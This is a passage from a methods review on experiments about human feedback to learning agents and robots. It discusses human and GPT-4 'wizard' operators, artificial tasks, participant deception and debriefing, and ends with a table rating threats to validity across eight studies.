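*Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2026) includes a table based on those guidelines. In the laboratory study, 24 people chose tasks for a robot arm by looking at objects, and an experimenter sitting behind the participant started the matching program. According to the table, the experimenter knew the hypothesis and made one error. The researchers discarded that session and replaced the participant.

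The arm took between one and five seconds to respond, which is long enough for people to react to the wait. The operator knew the order of the tasks in advance and could have started the right program even when the eye tracker was slightly off, so a real automatic system might seem less reliable. The operator's knowledge of the hypothesis is less worrying, because the researchers had made no specific predictions about participants' reactions.

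Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024), in *On LLM Wizards*, replaced the human operator with the language model GPT-4. Before it talked to people, they had it hold 131 conversations with simulated users, also played by GPT-4. The operator's messages were almost never toxic, but consecutive messages became more alike as a conversation went on, and some conversations drifted off track. Newer models may do better, but experimenters would still need to test the one they plan to use and keep the same version throughout the experiment.

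A language model doesn't get tired, and it can't respond to a participant's frown if it receives only text. It may still give two participants different answers to the same remark, and the experimenter has to check those answers before labeling them right or wrong. GPT-4's messages had an average sentiment of 0.73 on a scale from −1 to 1. Leyzberg and colleagues' results suggest that people may teach the model differently if it stays this cheerful after every mistake.

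### Tasks nobody cares about

"Artificial" can mean that nothing is at stake, that the goal isn't the participant's own, that the right answer is too obvious, or that the session is too short. These problems affect the results in different ways.

Low stakes mostly make reactions weaker and less frequent. Someone waiting for coffee has more reason to react to a robot's mistake than someone hearing about a recipe they will never cook. Experimenters can test this by changing the payment and keeping the script the same. But payment does not seem to keep participants from doing what they think the experimenter wants. In the 2017 version of their paper, de Quidt and colleagues found little difference between real-money and hypothetical choices in how people responded to being pushed toward a particular choice.

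A goal that participants don't share can reverse the meaning of their feedback. If everyone is equally consistent, a minority who want the opposite of the assigned goal only weaken the group's average feedback, which reverses when more than half of the people want the opposite. But if a system learns from just one person, and that person wants the opposite, all of the feedback points the wrong way. Participants could choose their own goal from a short list and record it privately before the session, so that the experimenter has a label that reflects what they want.

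Obvious answers make people's feedback look more accurate than it would be in a difficult task, where people may even prefer the wrong answer. Most people can tell whether a dog is walking on the grass, but Wu and Aji's online workers more often preferred a long answer with major errors to a short correct one. An experimenter who tested only easy cases would wrongly conclude that approval also indicates correctness in harder ones. Gradually increasing the difficulty, while still knowing the correct answers, would show where approval stops indicating correctness.

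Short sessions capture people's reactions while the agent is still new to them. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues warn that novelty could strongly affect opinions of the system in their online survey, where only one participant had ever used a robotic arm. More time usually changes the strength of feedback, but it can also make its sign uncertain. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, the walk that earned virtual dogs a net reward after two perfect days no longer had a clearly positive value after seven.

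Repeated sessions would help, but only if researchers report how long they last. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) covers 325 studies from three years and lists interaction length among the details that researchers often fail to report properly.

### Deception and debriefing

Most live experiments with scripted agents depend on participants believing something false, usually that the agent is learning. Mummolo and Peterson suggest that researchers may not need to disguise the purpose of many survey experiments, but their evidence does not justify telling participants that an agent is scripted. Participants who know why researchers are studying praise can still try to teach the agent, but they have no reason to try if they know it cannot learn.

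Experimenters can sometimes avoid the lie by asking people to judge recordings. They could also tell participants beforehand that some agents learn and others follow a script, without saying which is which. This would be more honest, but people might spend the session trying to work out which kind they had.

When deception is necessary, it should not cost participants anything. Wang and colleagues, for example, paid everyone the full bonus. Researchers also need to tell participants the truth afterwards and make clear which mistakes were planned, because four of Hayes and colleagues' 11 participants partly blamed their own teaching for the robot's failures. People whose faces were recorded should also be able to withdraw the recordings, since they agreed to take part without knowing what the researchers wanted to see.

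Deception also causes problems for other researchers, because each new cover story may make the next participant harder to convince. Orne observed that knowledge of deception was so common among students that they often distrusted psychologists who were telling the truth.

### The eight cases compared

The ratings show how likely each threat is to change the main conclusion of each case.

| Case | Guessed purpose | Disbelief | Artificial task |
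|---|---|---|---|
| AIBO's games | Medium: people who knew they were there to teach may have praised and scolded more clearly than owners would | Medium: the easy games were convincing, but few people thought AIBO learned Connect Four | Medium: most moves were easier to judge than a robot's behavior at home |
| Virtual dogs trained with praise | Low: nothing in the task pointed to reward loops | Low: dogs that really learned received similar feedback | Medium: the instructions stressed the path as well as the house |
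| One step after three histories | High: the instructions described dogs as bad, alright or good | Medium: only some of the dogs seemed to respond to ratings | Medium: people had only three short trips to form an opinion |
| Correcting a robot arm | Low: the researchers had predicted the opposite result for timing | Medium: the incompetent arm kept failing however often people corrected it | Medium: waiting until the last moment did no damage |
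| Faces watching a taxi | Low for paid participants, higher for the friends in the live test | Low: in the main test, people were watching and had no reason to expect a response | Medium: the stakes were real but small |
| Mistakes by coffee and recipe robots | Low in the hallway, medium in the laboratory, where a button drew attention to mistakes | Low in the hallway, medium in the laboratory, where the robot ignored people's faces | Low in the hallway, high in the laboratory, where mistakes had no consequences |
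| Choosing between recorded paths | Medium: the training may have taught people what to count | Low: the paths were finished before anyone judged them | High: people had only just learned the goal, and their pay did not depend on it |
| Planted flaws in written answers | Medium: questions about errors came before the ratings | Low: readers did not need to believe that the system was learning | High: readers did not have to rely on the answers |
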